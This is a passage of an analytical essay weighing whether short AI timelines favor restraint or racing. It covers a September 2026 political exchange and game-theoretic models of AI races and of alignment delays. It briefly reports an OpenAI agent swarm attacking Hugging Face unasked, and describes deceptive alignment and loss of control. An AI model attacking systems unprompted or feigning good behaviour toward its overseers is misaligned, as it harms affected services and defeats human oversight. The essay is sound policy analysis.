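# Do short AI timelines favor restraint or racing? The premises that decide

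## Why do people who expect powerful AI soon draw opposite conclusions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all of it. People with short timelines expect AGI or something stronger within roughly the next few years. Many of them favor restraint, which means that developers build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, more slowly than they could, by pausing, pacing or submitting to binding oversight, alone or together with others. Others favor racing, which means speeding up to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival does, with less caution. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. Both camps share the same forecast, so something else must explain their disagreement.

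### The American exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had become good enough at building their successors that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of agents made by OpenAI, a competitor, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian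 ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, though neither endorsed his whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman backed pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Amodei had asked for much more than holding back releases.

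President Trump responded on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He acknowledged that guardrails were possible. The next day he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in KNBA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

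House Speaker Mike Johnson made the China argument most plainly, telling reporters on 15 September that a moratorium would lose the country its edge, with serious consequences for national security. Yet he did not object to companies slowing down voluntarily, and he wanted independent auditors and transparency, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of a White House advisory council, likewise told the companies' executives to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. By contrast, Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, asked for decisive action to slow development.

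Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position takes more care to state. His starkest line, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", dates from 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, as Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* makes clear. He was therefore not replying to Amodei. A week later he testified before a House committee, where a member remarked that it did not matter who developed superintelligence first, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026). Bessent disagreed: "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", in the words that Yeni Şafak quoted in *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On the slowdown itself, what he attacked was the exemption from liability that he said the companies wanted in return, as FedScoop reported in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability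 exemptions for AI labs*. He wanted the United States to stay ahead and wanted developers to pay for the damage they cause. Neither demand amounts to a rejection of slower development as such. (Experts quoted in the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw an attempt to contain China in both American positions.)

None of these statements shows that the officials share Amodei's timeline. Trump doubted the dangers, Johnson wanted to handle AI as the country had handled earlier technologies, and Sacks conceded that he does not see what the companies see in their laboratories. Bessent came closest when he cited Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a step toward AGI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*), but someone can believe that and still expect AGI to be far off. So the disagreement may be partly about the forecast, or about how dangerous the technology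 would be, and only partly about what to do.

The forecasts do differ widely. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Mateusz, who analyzed the race argument at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, thought progress might plateau or another "AI winter" might set in, in which case AGI would not arrive soon.

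Amodei himself is a clearer example of one forecast leading to two conclusions. According to Mateusz, two 2024 essays did the most to spread the argument that the United States must get to powerful AI first: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Two years later, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also that developers must slow down enough to steer safely.

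### The two inferences, written out

Stripped to what people often say aloud, the argument for restraint has one premise:

1. AGI or more capable AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Therefore the United States should slow its development of frontier AI.

So has the argument for racing:

1. AGI or more capable AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Therefore the United States should speed up its development of frontier AI.

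An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The arguments from short timelines to restraint and to racing are both invalid. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2029, getting it to do what its developers intend will take a few months of ordinary engineering, and a hostile rival is six weeks behind. Slowing down would then be a mistake. Now suppose AGI will arrive in 2029 but nobody will yet know how to control it, so whichever country builds it first will cause a disaster for everyone. In that case, speeding up would be a mistake. To support a recommendation, either argument also needs auxiliary premises, which are claims about what each policy would cause and a standard for comparing the results.

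With them, the argument for restraint looks like this:

1. Unless developers slow down, AGI or more capable AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. At that speed developers will not have made it safe, and the result could be catastrophic misuse or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and humans cannot correct or stop them.
3. Developers would use extra time to reduce that danger substantially.
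4. Slowing down would not do as much harm as it prevents, whether by handing an advantage to a rival or by delaying AI's benefits.
5. A government should choose the policy with the lower expected harm, counting each possible harm in proportion to its probability.
6. Therefore the United States should slow its development of frontier AI.

And the argument for racing:

1. AGI or more capable AI will probably arrive within a few years.
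2. The first country to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage over the second.
3. China would put that advantage to much worse use than the United States would.
4. China will press on whatever the United States does, and will probably arrive first unless the United States speeds up.
5. Speeding up would not add enough danger of misuse or loss of control to cancel the gain.
6. A government should choose the policy with the lower expected harm.
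7. Therefore the United States should speed up its development of frontier AI.

Johnson's case against a moratorium includes something close to the fourth premise of the racing argument but doesn't state the fifth. Amodei supplies the second and third premises of the argument for restraint, and he answers the fourth by claiming that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Each of these claims could turn out to be false without changing the forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

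Mateusz divides the American race argument differently, into four theses. The first is that it is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one so large that no rival can resist it or later undo it. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage. The third is that the United States can get it under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that trying to get it is the country's best option, even if the attempt provokes rivals into a matching project or, at the extreme, a pre-emptive strike. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the fourth, because a race could put the United States further ahead of China and still leave it worse off than if no race had happened. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing more often skip the fourth thesis by saying that China would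 race anyway.

The date still matters. A near date leaves less time for safety research, which strengthens the case for restraint. It also leaves less time for a country that has fallen behind to recover, or for diplomats to negotiate, which strengthens the case for racing. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, but makes sense now because researchers can learn from current models. If he is right, being close to powerful AI makes a delay useful. But this too is a claim about what extra time would achieve, and someone with the same timeline can reject it.

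### Six premises that could tip the choice

1. **Alignment difficulty.** If making very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend takes more time than the present pace allows, a delay could prevent a disaster, whereas if the task is easy, or if waiting does not help with it, a delay buys little.
2. **The lead.** A country a year or more ahead can spend months on safety and still finish first, which a country ahead by a few weeks cannot do.
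3. **First-mover advantage.** If the first to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, coming second to a hostile state may be intolerable, but if the follower soon has much the same technology, haste wins little that lasts.
4. **The offense-defense balance.** If AI makes attacking cheaper and more effective than defending, a country that falls behind is exposed, while if defense gains more, a latecomer can still protect itself.
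5. **Reciprocity.** If a rival would answer restraint with restraint, holding back lowers the danger from both sides, and if it would press on regardless, holding back gives away ground.
6. **Verification and enforcement.** An agreement is worth signing if its members can detect a breakout, in which one party secretly resumes development to get ahead, early enough to respond; otherwise whoever keeps the agreement pays for whoever breaks it.

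### Between racing and a ban

The word "slowdown" covers very different policies, and Johnson and Amodei disagree less than their headlines suggest. Johnson rejected a moratorium, but Amodei had not proposed one. Amodei writes in his essay that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

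The position closest to racing is binding oversight without delay, in which the law requires companies to undergo audits, disclose incidents or pay for damage but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Bessent's reliance on liability fits this position, and Johnson's use of auditors would too if he made them compulsory. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) also looks for a middle course, after considering an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to pace frontier AI development.

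A leader can go further and use part of its lead for safety testing and repair while still meaning to finish first. In one-sided slowing, a company or country holds back whatever the others do, even if that means not finishing first. Sacks invited the executives to try this, but it is the option that an executive who fears competitors has most reason to refuse. Under a conditional agreement, each party holds back only as long as the others do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, asked for something like this when he urged "mutual slowing" by the United States and China, and the global step of Amodei's plan has a similar aim. The strictest option is a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

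Washington's offers to Beijing have been near the mild end of this range. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). By November, they had a dialogue on incidents and on testing models before release, but it included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

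### Restraint and racing as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model the problem of a rival who may or may not hold back. Suppose countries A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better. *x* is the payoff a country gets by racing while its rival holds back. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

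| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| **A races** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Let *x* be 4. A then does better by racing whether B restrains (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, a best reply to everything the other side might do. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone.

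Now let *x* be 2. Racing is still the best reply to racing, but the best reply to restraint is restraint, since 3 beats 2. The game is now a stag hunt with two Nash equilibria. In one, both countries restrain, and in the other, both race. Neither country has a dominant strategy, so what A should do depends on what it expects of B. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint therefore pays better when *q* is above one half. For other values of *x* below 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − *x*), which is two-thirds at *x* = 2.5 and approaches 1 as *x* approaches 3. Once *x* passes 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing pays better for A whatever B does.

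Much of the disagreement between Trump and Coxon can be read as a disagreement about *x*. If winning the AI race means winning overall, *x* is high. If the winner cannot control what it has built, *x* is low, perhaps disastrously low. A critic whom Mateusz quotes calls that situation a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. An agreement with working verification would also lower *x*, because a country caught cheating would gain less from it. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if the two countries liked each other no better than before.

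## What do formal models say about when racing is rational?

The game in the previous section used invented payoffs. Since 2013, researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from quantities that people can at least argue about, such as the chance of a catastrophe or the value of finishing first, and then to work out when racing is the best choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first such model for AI. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at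 1 minus its enmity toward that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams take less care the more they dislike one another and the more haste counts relative to skill. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster and, more surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about capabilities. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and each one's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the model gives a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to one in three when each team knows only its own capability, and to five in twelve when each knows both. A leader that knows its rival's capability takes care equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore takes only a fifth of full precautions.

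No team in this model can stay out of the race, and nothing in it depends on when AI arrives. Later models add a choice about pace, and one also adds a timeline.

### RAND's model with a single decision

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose once, without seeing each other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. These correspond to restraint and racing. One of the two countries is certain to build AGI whatever they choose, so restraint here means building it more carefully, which is much less than a ban. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research organization, and their model needs four quantities:

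- *A* is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the probability that a country that restrains still finishes first when its rival races. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has a chance of 0.5.
- *c* is the harm that each country suffers if at least one of them races, whether from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

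(In the previous section *A* and *B* were the countries and *x* was a payoff, so the letters have changed their meaning.) Country 1 can then expect the following:

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country 1 races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose country 2 restrains. By racing, country 1 raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. On average that is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which I'll shorten to *G*, for gain. Racing also brings the harm *c*. So racing is the better reply to restraint if

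*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If country 2 races, the harm *c* will come whatever country 1 does, but racing still raises country 1's chance of finishing first from *x* to 0.5. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing. If *G* is greater than *c*, racing is also the best reply to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *G* is less than *c*, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the game is a stag hunt.

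Abraham and colleagues put no numbers on these quantities, so the values here are only illustrative. Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, which makes *G* equal to 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. With *c* = 1, a country gets 6.6 by racing alone and 6 if it and its rival both restrain, so both race and end up with 5. With *c* = 3, racing alone yields only 4.6, so a country that trusts its rival to restrain will restrain too. Restraint yields more on average when the chance that the rival restrains exceeds *G*/*c*, which is 1.6/3, or about 53%. This threshold falls as the shared harm *c* grows.

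Some of the premises from the previous section correspond to terms in this calculation. Alignment difficulty raises *c*, first-mover advantage is the gap between *A* and *B*, and *x* measures how much haste changes who finishes first. The calculation doesn't include the date of AGI.

### What happens when the date comes in

The repeated version of the game accounts for when AGI arrives. In each round, both countries choose a pace. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive and the game continues. Otherwise it arrives, and the countries receive the payoffs in the table above. Until then, they earn returns from less advanced AI. Each earns *C* per round when both restrain, and a country that races while its rival restrains earns *F* per round. A low *p* means a short timeline. The countries collect these interim returns for an average of nine rounds before AGI arrives if *p* = 0.9, but only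 one if *p* = 0.5.

In the simplest case each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable, in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) · ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

The condition is easier to read after multiplying both sides by *p*/(1 − *p*), the average number of rounds before AGI:

*G* − *c* < (*p*/(1 − *p*)) · (*C* − *F*).

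The left side is what a country gains when AGI arrives from having raced against a restrained rival, and the right side is what it loses by racing in the meantime. Either side can be positive or negative, and the table shows when mutual restraint is stable in each of the four resulting cases.

| | Restraint earns more in the meantime (*C* > *F*) | Racing earns more in the meantime (*C* < *F*) |
|---|---|---|
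| **Racing pays when AGI arrives (*G* > *c*)** | Only if AGI is far enough away | Never |
| **Racing costs more than it gains when AGI arrives (*G* < *c*)** | Always | Only if AGI is near enough |

The timeline matters only when one consideration favors restraint and the other favors racing. A short timeline then gives more weight to the payoffs on arrival, whichever policy they favor.

This example keeps the illustrative values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, and first sets *c* = 1 and *C* − *F* = 0.2. A country that races alone gains 0.6 when AGI arrives and loses 0.2 in every round before that. At *p* = 0.9 it would lose nine times 0.2, or 1.8, to gain 0.6, so it shows restraint. At *p* = 0.5 it would lose only 0.2 for the same gain, so it races. It switches from restraint to racing when *p* falls below 0.75, so in this example a short timeline breaks restraint.

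If instead *c* = 3 and *C* − *F* = −0.5, racing alone lowers a country's payoff by 1.4 when AGI arrives but raises it by 0.5 in every round until then. These gains total 4.5 at *p* = 0.9, enough to make the country race, but only 0.5 at *p* = 0.5, so it restrains itself. It switches from restraint to racing at about *p* = 0.74, so this time a short timeline sustains restraint.

In their summary, Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim payoffs then matter more. But this helps cooperation only if the interim payoffs favor restraint, which they list as a separate condition. The second example shows that short timelines don't always make restraint harder, although a reader who considered only the remark about *p* would conclude that they do.

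*F* may well exceed *C*, because a country whose companies release stronger models sooner probably sells more of them. If *F* is larger, then in this version of the model a nearer AGI can only help restraint or make no difference.

But this version also lets a country that cheats race for years against a rival that never responds. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries restrain until one races, and then both race for good. A country that cheats then races alone for only one round. Suppose that each country earns 0.5 less per round when both race than when both restrain. In the first example, restraint now survives at any *p* above about 0.3, instead of 0.75. In the second, it survives at *p* = 0.9 as well as at *p* = 0.5, so it no longer depends on a short timeline. With retaliation, the summary in favor of a high *p* looks more accurate,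 since a long future gives both sides more to lose.

Even so, the direction of the effect isn't fixed. If both countries earned 0.5 more per round by racing together than by restraining together, say because faster progress gave everyone better products, the threat of a race would deter neither of them. In the second example, restraint would then again fail at *p* = 0.9 and hold at *p* = 0.5. When AGI is imminent, there are no later rounds in which to punish cheating, so the choice again depends only on whether *G* exceeds *c*. Abraham and colleagues stress that retaliation also requires a country to notice that its rival has cheated.

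In the model, *p* is the same whatever the countries do, which is odd for a debate about timelines. Racing changes who builds AGI and how dangerous it is, but doesn't make it arrive sooner. Restraint doesn't delay AGI either, although most of its advocates want that delay.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

RAND's *c* combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, separates them. The essay criticizes, among others, Hunter Ash's argument on social media that mutual deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that if the other side builds AGI in secret and it turns out to be aligned, you have lost and cannot retaliate.

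In the essay's game each side either builds superintelligence or holds back, and here holding back means not building it at all. If neither builds, each gets 0. Whoever builds first loses control of its AI with probability *P*, in which case both sides get −*D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser −*W*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. One side's expected payoffs are then:

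| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* | −*PD* |

If the other side builds, building is the better reply for any *P* below 1, because the risk of doom is there anyway. If the other side holds back, building is worse than holding back when *PD* is greater than (1 − *P*)*W*. Rearranged, this is

*P* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

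The game is a stag hunt above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

The threshold depends only on the payoffs from building alone and from nobody building, so the fear of losing, however great, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is the essay's best point against Ash, but it answers less of his worry than it seems to, because the loser's payoff still affects how confident a country must be that the other side will hold back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks the other side is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the figure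 rises to 71%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still refuse to hold back first. The essay concedes that assurance and verification are the hard part.

The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both put *P*, the chance of an AI catastrophe, at 10% or more. That would be enough to favor restraint if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But Amodei and Musk run companies, and a treaty would be between governments. Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest a low estimate of *P* and a very high one of *W*. A reader commenting on the essay objected that winning could be as good as doom is bad, for instance to a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from aging and death. The threshold would then be 50% again.

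Like RAND's single-decision model, this one has no dates, but a short timeline can still affect *P*. If developers need years of research to make superintelligence safe and don't get them, *P* goes up, and a prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt. In that case, the same forecast that frightens people into racing also makes an agreement easier to sustain, provided that governments believe in the danger. Katja Grace of AI Impacts goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), doubting that going fast is clearly good for anyone, even selfishly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, a higher shared risk makes rational players race under a wider range of conditions.

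### What changes when one country is ahead?

The players in the models so far are equals, but in most American arguments the United States is ahead and China is catching up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each of which either races or pauses. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

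A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both countries lose some multiple of the value of a safe win. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if the winner has paused and 15% if it has raced, a figure that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

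The *capability gap* measures how far ahead the Frontrunner is. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the same scale. *Uncertainty* determines how reliably the country that is ahead wins. When both countries make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−gap/uncertainty)). With a gap of 0.2, its chance of winning is 88% if the uncertainty is 0.1 and 73% if it is 0.2.

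Write *w* for the winner's advantage, σ for the uncertainty and *r* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if the cost of a catastrophe is at least

(*w*/0.15) · (1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) · *r* − 1,

and the best reply to a racing rival if it is at least

(0.85*w*/0.15) · (*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) · *r* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *r*. The likelier the rival is to win, the worse a catastrophe has to be before pausing makes sense. Depending on where the cost falls, the two countries find themselves in one of four "worlds":

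- **Safe Harmony:** a catastrophe would be so costly that both pause, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- **Preemption:** both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- **Subversion:** the Frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the Laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

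For two countries that are level, the formulas give these ranges for the cost of a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner gains less of an advantage. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

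A capability gap makes the two countries' incentives diverge. If the Frontrunner has a gap of 0.2 in the first row of the table, both countries race when the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses even though the Laggard races, and both pause only above 3.6. Once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the value of a sprint, Subversion replaces Trust. A comfortable lead thus allows the leader to be careful without any promise from its rival, but it also gives the rival more reason to gamble. Diplomacy aimed at building trust would then address the wrong problem, because the Laggard races to avoid losing, not out of fear that the Frontrunner will race.

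The results match the essay's when the assumptions are the same. Suppose the chance of doom is 15%, uncertainty is close to zero and the countries are level. A lone racer is then sure to win, and pausing becomes the better choice once a catastrophe is worth −2.33 or less. Each country expects 0.5 when both pause, so winning is worth 0.5 more than that (*W*) and a catastrophe 2.83 less (*D*). *W*/(*W* + *D*) is therefore 15%, the same as the chance of doom.

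That agreement supports the algebra more than the conclusion that Roussel and colleagues draw for a moratorium. In their equations, one country still wins when both pause, and it wins without risk. This describes a perfectly safe race to superintelligence better than it describes a ban, and it assumes that enough care removes the danger completely. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but raising it only brings the contest closer to a coin toss, without making it more likely that both countries fail. The results also depend heavily on the 15% figure. At 5%, with a correspondingly smaller speed gain from racing, the cost at which two evenly matched countries leave Preemption rises from 1.6 to 2.9, because a pause removes less danger.

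Roussel and colleagues think the world may be moving toward a stable moratorium, since governments and the public increasingly fear loss of control. Their evidence includes the open letters of 2023, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern about AI, but the model's outcome depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. A government can become more afraid of AI while becoming even more eager to win. Trump's and Bessent's statements about winning point toward Preemption.

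### Assumptions that could change the answer

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose instead that, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3 as before, country 1 believes the shared harm *c* is 3 while country 2 believes it is 1. Country 2 will race whatever country 1 does. Country 1 knows this and races too, although it would have been willing to restrain if country 2 had also believed the harm was 3. Restraint therefore requires both governments to believe in the danger and each to know that the other does.

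The models also treat each country as a single player that directs its own companies. This assumption fits the United States poorly, as the public disagreement among Amodei, Trump and Sacks shows. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party trying to win the next election may choose policies that hurt the country in the long run. The number of players also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' example where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

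Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, gives countries more than two options by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeated play could sustain restraint in the earlier RAND model, but it makes the rivalry worse in this one. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

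Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might benefit from the leader's work, so *B* could exceed *A*, and a country would then have little reason to hurry. They also acknowledge that two racers may be more dangerous than one. If the second racer added harm greater than *G*, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival raced, and a pledge to match the rival's speed would be a mistake.

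Finally, Armstrong, Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues all assume that going faster adds risk. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste might instead cause small accidents early, which could turn the public against AI and stall the country that was hurrying. Speed might also have little to do with risk. If it had no effect, *c* would be zero, and two countries that raced would do as well as two that restrained.

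## How hard is alignment, and would more time make AI safer?

The risk of catastrophe from fast AI development favors restraint only to the extent that slower development would reduce it. People often confuse the size of the risk with the size of that reduction. An adviser who puts the risk at 75% and expects a year's delay to lower it to 72% is far more alarmed than one who puts it at 10% and expects a year's delay to lower it to 4%. But the second adviser has twice as much reason to wait, because they expect the delay to reduce the risk by six percentage points rather than three.

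Amodei and Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, but that figure doesn't measure how much a delay would reduce it. The threshold in the previous section applies only if holding back removes the whole danger. A temporary pause would remove only part of it, if any.

### Easy, hard or out of reach

If alignment is easy, the safety work that companies do anyway will be enough, and a delay adds little safety. Nora Belrose came close to this view in a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, which Scott Alexander summarized in *Pause For Thought*. Companies had trained language models to refuse offensive requests, and Belrose took this as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Other participants replied that such training could produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well toward people who have power over it while pursuing different goals. The debate didn't settle the question,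 because good behavior in tests is consistent with both views.

If alignment is hard but solvable, months or years of extra work can decide whether humans keep control. Amodei seems to have this case in mind, since he hopes pacing could add a year or two for research and testing. Some participants in the 2023 debate favored what Alexander calls a surgical pause, in which the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and resume just before a rival caught up.

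Alignment may also be so hard that governments could not sustain a long enough delay to solve it. In that case, the only way to prevent disaster is not to build the technology. Alexander can imagine a total stop lasting a few decades, but not much longer, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let people train dangerous AI on a laptop. Such a stop would only postpone the disaster, though that would matter a great deal to everyone alive in the meantime. Racing would do no better, since it makes little difference whose AI escapes control.

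Easy alignment would satisfy only one premise of the argument for racing. But beliefs about how hard alignment is explain much of why people favor restraint or racing. David Manheim, who took part in the debate and wanted regulators to monitor frontier AI, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. The participants who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause.

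### How a delay could reduce the danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what happens to the danger when developers slow down. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats an irreversible loss of control as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Two things create hazard and a third reduces it:

- **State hazard** is the danger of operating AI at a given level of capability. It builds up with every month that developers spend at that level.
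- **Step hazard** is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.
- **Safety knowledge** lowers both hazards at every later level of capability. Safety research adds to it.

Write *h* for the state hazard per month, *k* for the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* for the speed at which capability grows, and *S* for safety knowledge. The hazard at any moment is then

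(*h* + *kv*) · *e*^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the monthly hazard. The monthly hazards sum to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). For example, if *H* is 1.39, the probability is 75%.

Now suppose that a developer slows down and learns nothing. It spends longer at each level, so it accumulates more state hazard, and it still has to climb the same distance, so the step hazard is unchanged. Slowing down has made matters worse. In this model a delay helps only through the safety knowledge that people gain from it, and a further month of pause lowers the total danger if

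*mA* > *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge that the month adds, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of standing still with the present system. If alignment is easy, *A* is small and there is little to save. If alignment is out of reach, *m* is close to zero and waiting only adds exposure. A pause does most good when a lot of danger lies ahead and research can remove it.

Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the example puts the chance at about 40%. Gan treats this regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and sets *m* so that the pause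 gives exactly 40%, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

The calculation assumes that time helps, so it can't be evidence for that claim, but it can show how much the result depends on it. In the table, the 40% is Gan's figure, and the other results come from putting different inputs into the same formula.

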